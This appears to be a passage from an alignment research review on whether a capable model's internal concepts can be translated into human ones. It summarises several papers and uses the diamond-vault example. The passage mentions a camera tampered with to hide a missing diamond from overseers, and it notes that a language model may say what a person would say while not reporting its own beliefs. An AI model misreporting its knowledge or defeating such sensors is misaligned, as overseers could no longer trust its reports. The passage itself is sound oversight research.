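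It also proves that when two agents make the same predictions, a concept in one agent's model has a translation in the other's if it meets certain conditions. Roughly, the concept must account for whatever separate pieces of evidence have in common, and each piece must be enough to reveal it. If the conditions hold approximately, so does the guarantee. A diamond usually comes close to meeting them, because its presence explains why a camera and a set of scales agree, and either could reveal it. But the guarantee is weakest when somebody has tampered with the camera, because a frozen picture reveals nothing about the diamond.

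*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) makes the stronger assumption that each feature people use to describe a situation is a weighted sum of the features in a very capable model. It cites many studies that found human concepts represented in this way. If this is right, translating "diamond" would require only one weight for each of the model's features, and a complexity penalty might then work. But the paper assumes that the translation is exact for future models. The studies it cites support this only for the concepts researchers looked for, so it is unclear how many others have no such translation.

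On the other side, *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) argues that people and machines each have concepts that the other lacks. Even concepts that seem shared would probably differ on closer inspection. The paper also warns that researchers are biased towards seeing human-like concepts in networks, and proposes inventing new words for what machines represent. It supports this position mostly with argument rather than measurement, but the position fits Lomasov and colleagues' finding that human concepts were harder to detect in the layers behind a chess network's best play.

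In *Concept frustration*, Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) tried to detect concepts that people lack. They define *frustration* as a contradiction that arises when a missing concept relates people's existing concepts in ways those concepts can't explain. For example, people who blame illness on bad air might find that some outbreaks occur near foul smells and others near a well with clear water, and be unable to reconcile the two until someone thinks of germs. Parisini and colleagues detected frustration in models' representations on artificial data and on real language and image tasks. Adding the missing concept to an interpretable model made its concepts match the machine's representations better.

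This is evidence that mismatches occur in present models and that people can repair some of them by adding a concept. It may help people notice that they are missing something, which would be useful in the vault. But people have to supply the new concept, and they don't have one for an effect that no human understands.

Models trained on large amounts of human writing seem likely to keep some representation of ordinary things such as diamonds, so the extreme case in which every familiar concept disappears probably does not describe present language models well. The evidence is weaker for a predictor trained only on footage and for systems far more capable than people.

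Language models also have a special reason to represent human concepts, because they have to predict what people write. But Christiano and colleagues point out that it may become harder to tell whether such a model uses words to express its own beliefs or to predict what a person would say.
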